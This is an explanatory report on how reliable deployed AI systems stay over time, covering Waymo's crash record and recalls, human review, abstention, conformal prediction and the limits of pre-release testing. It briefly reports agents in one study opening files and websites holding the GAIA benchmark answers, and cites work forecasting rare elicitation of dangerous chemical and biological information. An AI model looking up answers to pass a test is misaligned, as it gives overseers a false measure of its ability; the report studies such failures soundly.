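The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. If every invoice number made a new kind, each of the 10,000 invoices would be the only one of its kind and the estimated missing mass would be 100%, whereas if all invoices were a single kind, the estimate would be zero. A useful definition puts two cases in the same kind if an agent that has learned to handle one can also handle the other. The right grouping therefore depends on the agent, and a more capable agent needs fewer kinds.

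For the estimate to hold, new cases must also come from the same population as the old ones and arrive independently. Invoices from October are a poor guide to the year-end statements that arrive in January. If a supplier introduces a new layout and sends 40 invoices in it on the same day, the layout will not be counted among the kinds seen once, even though it was new that day. When new kinds of case arrive in bursts like this, the estimate can be much too low.

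If new kinds of cases keep arising, more data can't bring the missing mass down to zero. Suppose a new kind of invoice appears every five days, ten of them arrive before someone teaches the agent to handle them, and the agent gets half of those wrong. That adds an average of one wrong payment a day, or 0.1% of payments, however long the agent has been running. In general, extra failures per day equal v × m × f, where v is the number of new kinds per day, m is how many cases of each arrive before the agent learns it, and f is the share it gets wrong. Unlike gradual drift in the answers to familiar cases, this loss depends on how quickly someone notices each new kind and teaches the agent to handle it.

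### The safety record of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-documented AI systems to have operated for years where new situations keep arising. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five parts of the United States. They had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 it estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less frequent, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

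Waymo had earlier reported, in a paper accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections, across 56.7 million miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar result. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and includes only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in Phoenix than human drivers did, but weighting the human rates to match Waymo's mix of cities only changes the difference to 67%.

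Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where its figure is based on two crashes. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall, but about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk.

The 81% and Waymo's own 82% are similar, but they come from very different crash rates. Teoh and colleagues count 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in San Francisco, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Waymo adjusts the police figures for unreported crashes and for the districts where its cars drive most. It also counts more of its own crashes as causing injuries. Both sources show a large advantage for Waymo, but the exact size depends on these choices.

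Waymo's advantage has also been steady. In *From the road* (2026), which covers 220 million miles up to March, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes, the same percentage it reported at 170 million miles. These totals include all earlier miles, so they respond slowly to change. If the reduction had dropped to 77% in the most recent 50 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen by only about one percentage point. IIHS president David Harkey warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

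Crash rates also leave out many failures in unplanned situations, because most such failures don't end in a crash. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases and traffic jams.

### Two rules and a school bus

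US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, and wait until its red lights stop flashing and its stop arm folds away. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly but drove on too early.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, attributes the problem to a conflict with another rule, which told the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. This rule had caused no such trouble until a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars waiting for a bus then classified themselves as blocking it and drove past to get out of its way.

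Avižienis and colleagues would call the conflict a dormant fault that the new software activated. Both rules are sensible, and testing either one alone might not have exposed the problem. A system with 50 rules has 1,225 pairs that could conflict, and some conflicts involve more than two rules.

The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo found the cause in October and installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November, so the whole fleet had it 56 days after the first case. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault but no collisions.

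The school district in Austin documented 19 violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five happened after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured it about software updates. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update.

That explanation doesn't cover a case on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, says the car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The correction had removed one cause of the failure, but the failure could still happen for another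 reason.

In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made further improvements and has received no citations since March.

### A power cut and a flooded road

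On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they drove through more than 7,000 that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation of its decision from a remote worker, and with so many lights dark at once, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited in the road for replies and added to the congestion.

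Photographs and videos showed Waymo cars standing in the street with their hazard lights on during a power outage in San Francisco (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). The outage also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points to the danger of cars losing contact with remote staff during a fire or an earthquake. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some of the cars were blocking each other, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car separately.

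Each junction with dark traffic lights was a familiar case that day, but Waymo had not planned for so many at the same time. An estimate based on separate encounters with dark lights would have missed this risk, because it assumes that cases arrive independently. Waymo suspended its service during the power cut and three days later announced an update that gives cars information about regional outages, so that they can decide more often without requesting confirmation. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

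In the third incident, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but didn't stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted its service the same day at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. When Waymo filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing a permanent remedy.

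This recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been present for four years before an incident led to a recall. The quick response narrowed the conditions in which the cars operate. That is often the fastest way to restore reliability because the system doesn't have to learn anything, but the cars also do less driving.

Because all the cars run much the same software, a fault in one car is usually present in thousands. A single update can also correct the behaviour of the whole fleet, whereas a human driver who learns to handle a flooded road does not pass that skill on to other drivers.

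### Whether reasoning can replace experience

Missing mass measures how often new kinds of case arrive, but a system may still handle some of them correctly. Advocates of general-purpose models argue that these can handle a new kind of case by reasoning about it, as an experienced accountant can with an unfamiliar invoice. If the invoice agent failed on 5% of new kinds instead of 50%, its failures on new kinds would drop from 0.3% of all invoices to 0.03%. With the 1/k² tail, the same improvement through experience alone would take a hundred times as much data.

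Some evidence supports this view. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. OpenAI's agents also complete a growing share of research tasks without help, and such tasks are rarely exact repeats.

Waymo's expansion is indirect evidence, since its system only drives cars. In Atlanta, where its cars had covered just 8.6 million miles, Waymo reports 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Most situations in Atlanta are of kinds that the cars had already encountered elsewhere. If the system had to learn each street separately, it would probably have done much worse there than in Phoenix, where it had covered 92 million miles. The result shows that many apparently new cases are variations on old ones, but it is weaker evidence of how the system handles cases that are truly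 new.

However, in the benchmark of desktop tasks that had already gone wrong, agents missed the problem more often than they recognised it, and an agent that doesn't recognise a case as unusual has no reason to think about it differently.

Recognising the situation isn't always enough either. The Waymo car detected the flood and drove on at a lower speed. The cars that passed school buses also recognised them, but according to the recall report they "reasoned that it should proceed". That reasoning was based on a rule that was sensible in other situations. A system that reasons well from conflicting instructions can still reach the wrong conclusion, and it will repeat the mistake whenever the same conflict arises.

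Unlike many unplanned cases, an olympiad problem also contains everything needed to solve it. Reasoning should therefore help most with new kinds of case whose right answer follows from facts and rules the system already has, and less when the instructions leave the answer open. A capable agent might well notice that the two merged suppliers are billing for the same delivery and avoid paying twice. But if each supplier claims the money, the agent can't deduce from the invoices whether the company would rather pay one now or wait until they agree.

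## Human review and handing back uncertain cases

When two suppliers that have merged both bill for the same delivery, someone at the company has to decide which one to pay. Companies also use people to check ordinary cases. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. These checkers are part of the delegated system, so their mistakes count towards its error rate.

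### What a reviewer can remove

Suppose the agent would make 20 wrong payments a day without a final check. Let e be this raw error rate (2%), r the share of payments the clerk reviews, c the share of errors the clerk catches among them, and w the chance that the clerk spoils a correct payment. If the clerk picks payments at random,

remaining error = e(1 − rc) + r(1 − e)w.

A clerk who reviews a random quarter of the payments and catches 80% of the errors in them removes a fifth of all errors, which leaves 16 wrong payments a day. If the clerk also makes errors in 0.5% of the correct payments under review, that adds about one more wrong payment a day.

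The clerk catches more errors with the same amount of work if the agent can identify doubtful invoices. If the most doubtful quarter of invoices contains 70% of the errors, the clerk removes 80% of that 70%, or 56% of all errors, and about nine wrong payments remain. In the formula, the share of errors in the reviewed quarter replaces r in the first term.

Random review helps only if it corrects more errors than it introduces, which means ec must be greater than (1 − e)w. At a raw error rate of 2%, a clerk who catches 80% of errors does more harm than good if they spoil more than 1.6% of the correct payments. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.2%, that limit would fall to 0.16%. As an agent improves, a reviewer of constant quality therefore becomes less useful and may eventually lower reliability.

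### A proposed ceiling for delegated work

In the single-author preprint *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) tries to calculate the highest performance that a delegated system can sustain. The framework has a principal who hands over the work, an agent that does it, a scope of permitted tasks, and a corrector who reviews some of the results. It separates the agent's raw success rate from the corrected rate after review.

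A good corrector can hide an agent's decline, which Azevedo calls *masking*. Suppose the clerk reviews every payment and catches 80% of the errors. If the agent's raw success rate fell from 98% to 94%, the corrected rate would fall only from 99.6% to 98.8%. A company that saw only the corrected rate might decide that reviewing a random quarter of payments was enough, and the corrected rate would then drop to 95.2%. Azevedo advises recording both rates and basing the agent's freedom on the raw one. That is sensible, but it requires a record of what the agent would have done without correction.

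The preprint also gives the minimum share of cases that the corrector must review to reach a target:

r ≥ (target − raw success) / ((1 − raw success) × c).

To raise the invoice agent's accuracy from 98% to 99%, the clerk has to review 62.5% of payments. Even reviewing every payment can't raise it above 99.6%, because the clerk misses a fifth of the errors. This limit follows from the review formula if the clerk introduces no new errors.

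Azevedo's more ambitious ceiling does not hold up. It treats the agent's record of success as evidence that accumulates at a rate η and goes stale at a rate δ. New results pull the record towards the agent's true success rate, while the loss of old evidence pulls it back towards a starting value. The record settles at

(η × true success rate + δ × starting value) / (η + δ).

With a starting value of zero, even an agent that is always right cannot exceed η/(η + δ), which is 83% at the preprint's default settings of 10 and 2. With a starting value of one half, the limit would be 92%, so the supposed ceiling depends on what one assumes about an agent before there is any evidence. An agent that is always right delivers correct work 100% of the time, however much of its record has faded. Azevedo defines the quantity as an observed success rate, lets it fade like a degree of belief, and then treats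 the result as the quality of the delivered work. This mistake compounds in a chain of agents. Under this model, five perfect agents in a row would deliver correct work only 40% of the time without correction.

The preprint also proves a capacity theorem, which measures how much information can pass through a mixture of reviewed and unreviewed steps. The proof spreads information redundantly over many tasks, as error-correcting codes do, but a company cannot encode its invoices that way. Azevedo converts this capacity into an achievable success rate. For the invoice agent with a random quarter under review, that rate is 98.45%, slightly more than the 98.40% that the agent and the clerk would actually deliver.

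Azevedo's formula for how long a system can run without intervention is more useful. It divides the margin above the required success rate by the rate of drift, after a deduction for complex workflows. If we use a measured success rate instead of the faulty ceiling and make no deduction, the formula gives the invoice agent a 100-day maintenance deadline, the same as in the earlier drift example.

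The recommended division of work oddly gives an agent the most work on tasks where it succeeds 75% of the time, and less than half as much on tasks where it succeeds 98% of the time. Azevedo tested the framework in simulations built on its own assumptions and on one partly reconstructed workflow, and acknowledges that neither is a study of a production system.

### Errors that reviewers miss

The formulas treat the catch rate c as a constant, but people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target. The participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Attention also fades with time. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch for occasional double jumps by a pointer moving round a dial, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half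 hour.

A clerk who looks for two wrong payments in a hundred is in a similar position, although neither experiment involved checking an agent's work. Reviewing the doubtful quarter would also help here, because 5.6% of those payments are wrong, compared with 2% of all payments. The company could also plant wrong invoices among the real ones, as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Errors would then be less rare, and the company could measure the clerk's catch rate. If the clerk finds 80 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

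Reviewers may also defer to the machine. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group was right 82% and 46% of the time, respectively.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, failed its tests visibly, or contained a silent defect that the tests did not reveal. Participants readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. In the researchers'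 earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said that repeated success had led to less checking. A wrong payment is usually a silent defect because the bank processes it like any other payment.

Showing reviewers more of an agent's work does not necessarily help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents while they work, because reviewing only the outputs does not reliably catch errors. But in the user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who could read a log of an agent's steps still missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

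The size of these effects in ordinary work is uncertain. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight is either conceptual or relies on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. A company would therefore do better to measure its own reviewers' catch rate than to rely on one from an experiment.

### Incentives to check, and loss of skill

A reviewer may also have good reasons not to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how much work to hand to an AI system and how much effort to spend checking the results. The worker weighs the effort against the personal benefit of success and the loss from failure. If checking reveals an error, the worker redoes the task by hand.

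In the main illustration, the AI system gets 65% of tasks right and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 units from a success, loses 6 from a failure and loses 1 by checking at full effort. Suppose that the worker also loses 2.5 by doing a task by hand, and is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI system. A worker who could catch at most 17% of the AI system's errors does best by delegating everything and checking nothing, so the success rate falls from 75% to 65%. A worker who could catch up to 67% does best by delegating everything and catching 58% of the errors, which raises the success rate to 80%.

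Huang and colleagues prove that tiny differences in checking ability can lead to very different behaviour. If manual work costs only 1 unit in the same example, the worker switches from doing every task by hand to delegating every task at a certain level of ability. If manual work costs 2.5 units, checking effort rises smoothly from zero as ability improves. The abrupt change is therefore in how much the worker delegates, and checking need not change abruptly. The numbers are assumptions, but the model explains why an instruction to check everything may fail if a wrong payment costs the company far more than it costs the clerk.

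Reliance on AI can also erode the skill a reviewer needs. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person whose skill grows with practice and fades without it, and who delegates more when the AI system outperforms them. In the model's two stable outcomes, the person either becomes fully skilled and stops delegating or delegates everything and loses the skill.

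A better AI system makes losing the skill more likely. Suppose a person starts with a skill of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and delegates 20% of tasks at first. At the model's default rate of skill loss, this person ends up fully skilled if the AI system's skill is 0.5, but loses the skill entirely if it is 0.8. If the share delegated stayed at 20%, the person's skill would settle at about two thirds in both cases. A company could keep the share fixed by having its clerks process some invoices by hand. However, the model describes skill at doing a task, not at reviewing the AI system's work, and Huang and Vishnoi intend it as a guide to possible patterns, not a forecast.

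Some evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a control group, so other changes may have contributed.

### Review capacity when output grows

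AI systems can increase the work to be reviewed much faster than a company can add reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had called for output to double. Ten months later, each active developer was submitting about twice as many code changes as before. Total changes had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

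| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more changes than before, but the total number of changes tripled, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

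The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that many defects never lead to a reversal. Developers also can't reverse an error until someone notices it, and thinner review could delay that. The company had unusually generous AI budgets, so the figures may not be typical.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Reviewers' comments per line of code fell for every kind of change, including changes with no traceable use of AI.

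Suppose the invoice company's volume doubles to 2,000 invoices a day and the clerk still reviews a random 250. Review then removes 10% of the errors instead of 20%, which leaves 36 wrong payments a day. If the clerk instead rushes through 500 and the catch rate halves to 40%, there are still 36 wrong payments a day.

### Letting the agent decline a case

An agent can also decline a case and hand it to a clerk, instead of finishing it and having the clerk review the result. This is called *abstention*, and the share of cases the agent handles itself is its *coverage*. If the invoice agent hands back the most doubtful quarter of its invoices, it keeps 750 a day and gets six of them wrong, so 99.2% of its payments are right. The company gets this higher reliability in exchange for lower coverage.

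Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, express the reliability of the whole system as

coverage × success on accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × success on cases handed to people.

They warn that people may do worse on the second group because those cases are often harder. Their method therefore reports the lowest human success rate at which the system still meets its target. To reach 99% overall, the invoice company can make no more than ten wrong payments a day. The agent makes six, so the clerk can make at most four mistakes on 250 difficult invoices, a success rate of 98.4%.

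Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. On their own, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. Meeting a target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. How well a system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones can therefore matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

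Such figures can rest on assumed human success rates instead of measured ones. If reviewers were perfect, checking a random 29.6% of Sonnet 5's answers would raise its success rate to about 81%, above the 76% target. The target therefore includes a large allowance for reviewers' mistakes, sampling error, or both, and a different allowance would change the share of answers that need review.

Abstention can make a system worth using even if it is too unreliable on average. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares an AI system's knowledge to a bridge on irregularly spaced pylons, where longer spans are more dangerous. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres over the crossing. Someone who can tolerate an average of 6 metres should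 not cross blindly, even though the 5-metre average looks safe. Someone who can see the pylons can use the short spans and avoid the long ones. In this model the benefit depends on seeing where the system is reliable, but in practice the user often has only the system's own confidence score.

### Why confidence scores fail after a change

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches the actual success rate, so that 90% of answers given with 90% confidence are right. Developers can check this on past cases, but the match may not last. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on increasingly distorted images and other altered data. Confidence scores became less reliable as the data moved further from the training data, and good calibration on the original data was a poor guide to calibration on the altered data.

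Some changes make the agent's answers wrong without affecting its confidence score. When a new tax rule reverses the right answer for 10% of invoices, their text looks the same, so the agent reports the same confidence as before. Only about 88% of the answers it gives with 98% confidence are now right. It hands back as many invoices as before, and the clerk has no reason to check the others.

A change in the inputs can have the opposite effect. If a large supplier redesigns its invoices, the agent may become unsure about all of them and hand back hundreds in a day. A similar surge of requests overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut. An abstention rule therefore needs spare human capacity for unusual days, or a safe way to let cases wait.

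### Adjusting the threshold as answers arrive

*Conformal prediction* controls the error rate without relying on calibrated confidence. The system produces a set of possible answers instead of one. The invoice agent could pay the invoice when the set contains exactly one answer and otherwise pass it to the clerk.

To decide which answers belong in the set, the company takes past cases with known answers and uses the model to score how implausible each right answer is. To miss the right answer at most 1% of the time, it sets a cutoff that 99% of those scores fall at or below, with a small correction for sample size. The set for a new invoice includes every answer that scores at or below the cutoff. The 1% limit holds even for a poor model, but only if new cases come from the same population as the past ones.

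Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès removed that condition in 2021 with *adaptive conformal inference*. Their method changes the permitted error rate after every case:

new setting = old setting + γ × (target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 if it did not, and γ is the size of the adjustment. With a target of 1% and a γ of 0.01, each miss lowers the setting by 0.99 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.01 points. It takes 99 successes to offset one miss, so the setting can stay level only if one case in 100 is a miss.

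The setting cannot drift indefinitely. If it falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer, so it cannot miss and the setting rises again. If it rises above 100%, the set is empty, so it always misses and the setting falls. This keeps the sum of all adjustments within fixed limits, so the average miss rate must approach the target. If the setting starts at 1%, the gap between the average miss rate and the target after T cases is at most 10,000/T percentage points, or one percentage point after 10,000 cases. The proof makes no assumption about how the cases change, so it covers the new tax rule as well as slow drift.

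The method needs the right answers to keep arriving. The invoice company would reach 10,000 cases in ten days if it received the answers for all 1,000 invoices a day, but it would need 200 days if a clerk worked out the answers for only 50 a day. Late answers add to the wait, and a sudden change can cause many misses before the sets grow.

The method can also meet its guaranteed miss rate while the agent handles almost no invoices itself. If the agent can no longer tell one supplier's account from another's, the sets will contain many accounts and nearly every invoice will go to the clerk.

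The guarantee also doesn't apply to the payments the agent makes on its own. Suppose the sets for 1,000 invoices miss the right answer ten times, which meets the 1% target, and the agent automatically pays only the 100 invoices whose sets contain a single answer. If all ten misses are among those 100, 10% of the automatic payments are wrong. The misses can also fall on one kind of case. If German suppliers send 1% of the invoices, the agent could get every German invoice wrong and still meet the target.

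## Estimating the sustained level before deployment

Retraining, review and adaptive thresholds all depend on correct answers that arrive after release. Before release, the company has only its tests, its records and its experience with earlier systems. Tests measure common errors fairly well. If the invoice agent makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 test invoices, its error rate on similar invoices is probably between 1.7% and 2.3%. Rare, expensive failures and the effects of future changes are much harder to estimate.

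### What a clean test can show

Suppose the agent processes n independent test invoices without a serious failure, such as sending a very large sum to a fraudster. If its true rate of serious failure is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the result rules out any p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest p not ruled out satisfies n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this upper limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

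To show that serious failures affect no more than one invoice in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 trials without a serious failure, or a month's invoices. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000. One failure in 10,000 invoices would still mean one every ten days. To show that the agent causes no more than one serious failure a year on average, the company would need about 1.1 million clean trials, or three years' invoices.

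The trials must also be independent. If the agent handles either all or none of a supplier's invoices safely, 30,000 invoices from 300 suppliers count as only 300 trials. A run with no failures then rules out only that the agent fails on more than about 1% of suppliers.

More basically, Rabanser and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents lack three things the engineering definition of reliability assumes: a clear notion of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and it may encounter websites and tools that nobody listed in advance. The invoice agent fits the definition better because its range of tasks is narrow, but its conditions still change.

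### The classic limits

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing can't show that life-critical software is as reliable as it must be. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying without a break. Voting among several programs doesn't avoid the problem, because the calculated benefit depends on how rarely the programs fail together, and verifying that would take just as long.

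Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a person should believe after a clean test. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, then after n trials without a failure, the chance that the next n are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. So after a month without a serious failure, the odds of another such month are only about even. Anyone who wants to be confident of a much longer clean period needs other strong evidence.

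Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover in 12.5 years. Showing that they do 20% better would take about 11 billion miles.

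Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, close to the smaller figure. But they drove most of those miles in public service, and their software changed many times along the way. The calculation assumes that the driver stays the same, so strictly the count restarts at zero with each new version unless there is some reason to think the earlier miles still apply.

### Prior evidence, simulation and extrapolation

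Experience with similar systems can provide that reason. If the company judges its record with the previous version to be worth 10,000 clean trials of the new one, it needs only 20,000 more to reach the limit of one in 10,000. The number of trials saved depends on how similar the versions are, which is uncertain. Waymo's school-bus fault, which appeared after a software update, shows the risk of relying on a previous version's record.

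With simulation, the company could generate a million invoices and run the agent on all of them in a few days, but the rule of three would then apply only to generated invoices. If the generator never produces two merged suppliers billing for the same delivery, a million trials without an error provide no evidence of how the agent would handle that case.

A third reply is to measure how close the agent comes to failing, rather than just counting failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), work done mainly at Anthropic, estimates an *elicitation probability* for each test request, which is the chance that the model shows an unwanted behaviour if someone sends that request once. A request with a probability of 0.1% will usually look harmless in a single trial, but thousands of such requests will probably produce the behaviour at least once.

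The forecast concerns the most dangerous requests. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to fall as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log Q(n) by about the same factor. They fitted this pattern to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extrapolated it to larger numbers of requests.

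Suppose one invoice in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of leading to a serious failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The base-10 logarithms of these chances are −3 and −2, so a tenfold increase in the number of invoices moves the logarithm a third of the way to zero. If the pattern continues, one invoice in 10,000 has at least about a 4.6% chance (a logarithm of −1.33), and one in 100,000 has at least about a 13% chance (−0.89). The company would then expect some invoices to cause serious failures soon, even if its test contained none.

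Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

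The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Part of the error is unavoidable because chance determines the most dangerous request in any sample.

The method is also hard to apply from outside an AI company. Measuring a probability of 0.1% by repetition takes thousands of runs per request. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by reading the model's own probability for a specific answer. Many providers don't reveal that probability, and it doesn't exist for a payment made in 20 steps. Their forecasts also assume that test requests and later requests come from the same population. They point out that data from a trial with real users can partly address this, but can't account for changes over time.

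### Tests on later data

Testers can estimate how much accuracy a system would have lost in the past by developing it on older cases and testing it on newer ones. The company might test the agent on 1,000 invoices from the end of the development period and 1,000 from six months later. If the right answer changed for 0.01% of invoices each day, the error rate would rise from 2% to as much as 3.8%.

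Even then, the estimate of drift would be rough. Given sampling error alone, the rise could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, or a daily rate of 0.002% to 0.018%. With the late and scarce corrections assumed for this agent, the error that drift leaves after regular updates could be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%. Drift over the next six months may also differ from drift over the last six.

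Language models pose another problem, because their training text may already include the later period used to test them. In the working paper *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) cite success rates of about 77% on SWE-bench, a fixed set of software repairs, and 36% on a version that its makers keep updating. They treat the gap as a possible sign that models have seen the older answers. The two sets may also differ in difficulty and in the agents tested, so leaked answers may not explain all of the 41-point gap.

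Agents can also find leaked answers during a test. Rabanser and colleagues discovered that their agents could open a file containing the right answers to GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and reading files. The benchmark's name appeared in file paths, and some agents went directly to websites that hosted the answers. The researchers closed these routes before their final tests.

### Repeated runs, altered tasks and planted faults

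Repeating each task shows whether failures are scattered across tasks or concentrated in certain ones, but it is an inefficient way to estimate the average success rate. If the same invoices always fail, five runs on each of 2,000 invoices give a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for single runs on 10,000 invoices. A company therefore needs to test many different invoices first, then repeat runs on a smaller sample.

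Repeated runs also show how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them consistently. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría (2026) found that METR's agents had even odds of completing a task four times in a row only if it was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the tasks they had even odds of completing once. If all runs had the same constant hazard, the factor would be four. Testers should spread the runs over different days to keep shared faults from distorting the result.

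Perturbation tests change the task in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rewrite each instruction five times, with typing errors and abbreviations, and divided the agent's accuracy on the new versions by its original accuracy. They also renamed data fields and changed formats, such as "14:00" to "2:00 PM". For the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, the ratio ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 for rewritten instructions and from 0.82 to 1.00 for changed formats. Most agents lost less accuracy when formats changed than when instructions were rewritten.

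Raj and colleagues found the opposite. Their agents withstood rewording but often changed course when the structure of the task changed. But their structural changes were more drastic. In one, the agent had to fetch a software problem's description from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the instructions. A perturbation test measures sensitivity to the changes its designers chose, so a good score may not carry over to later changes.

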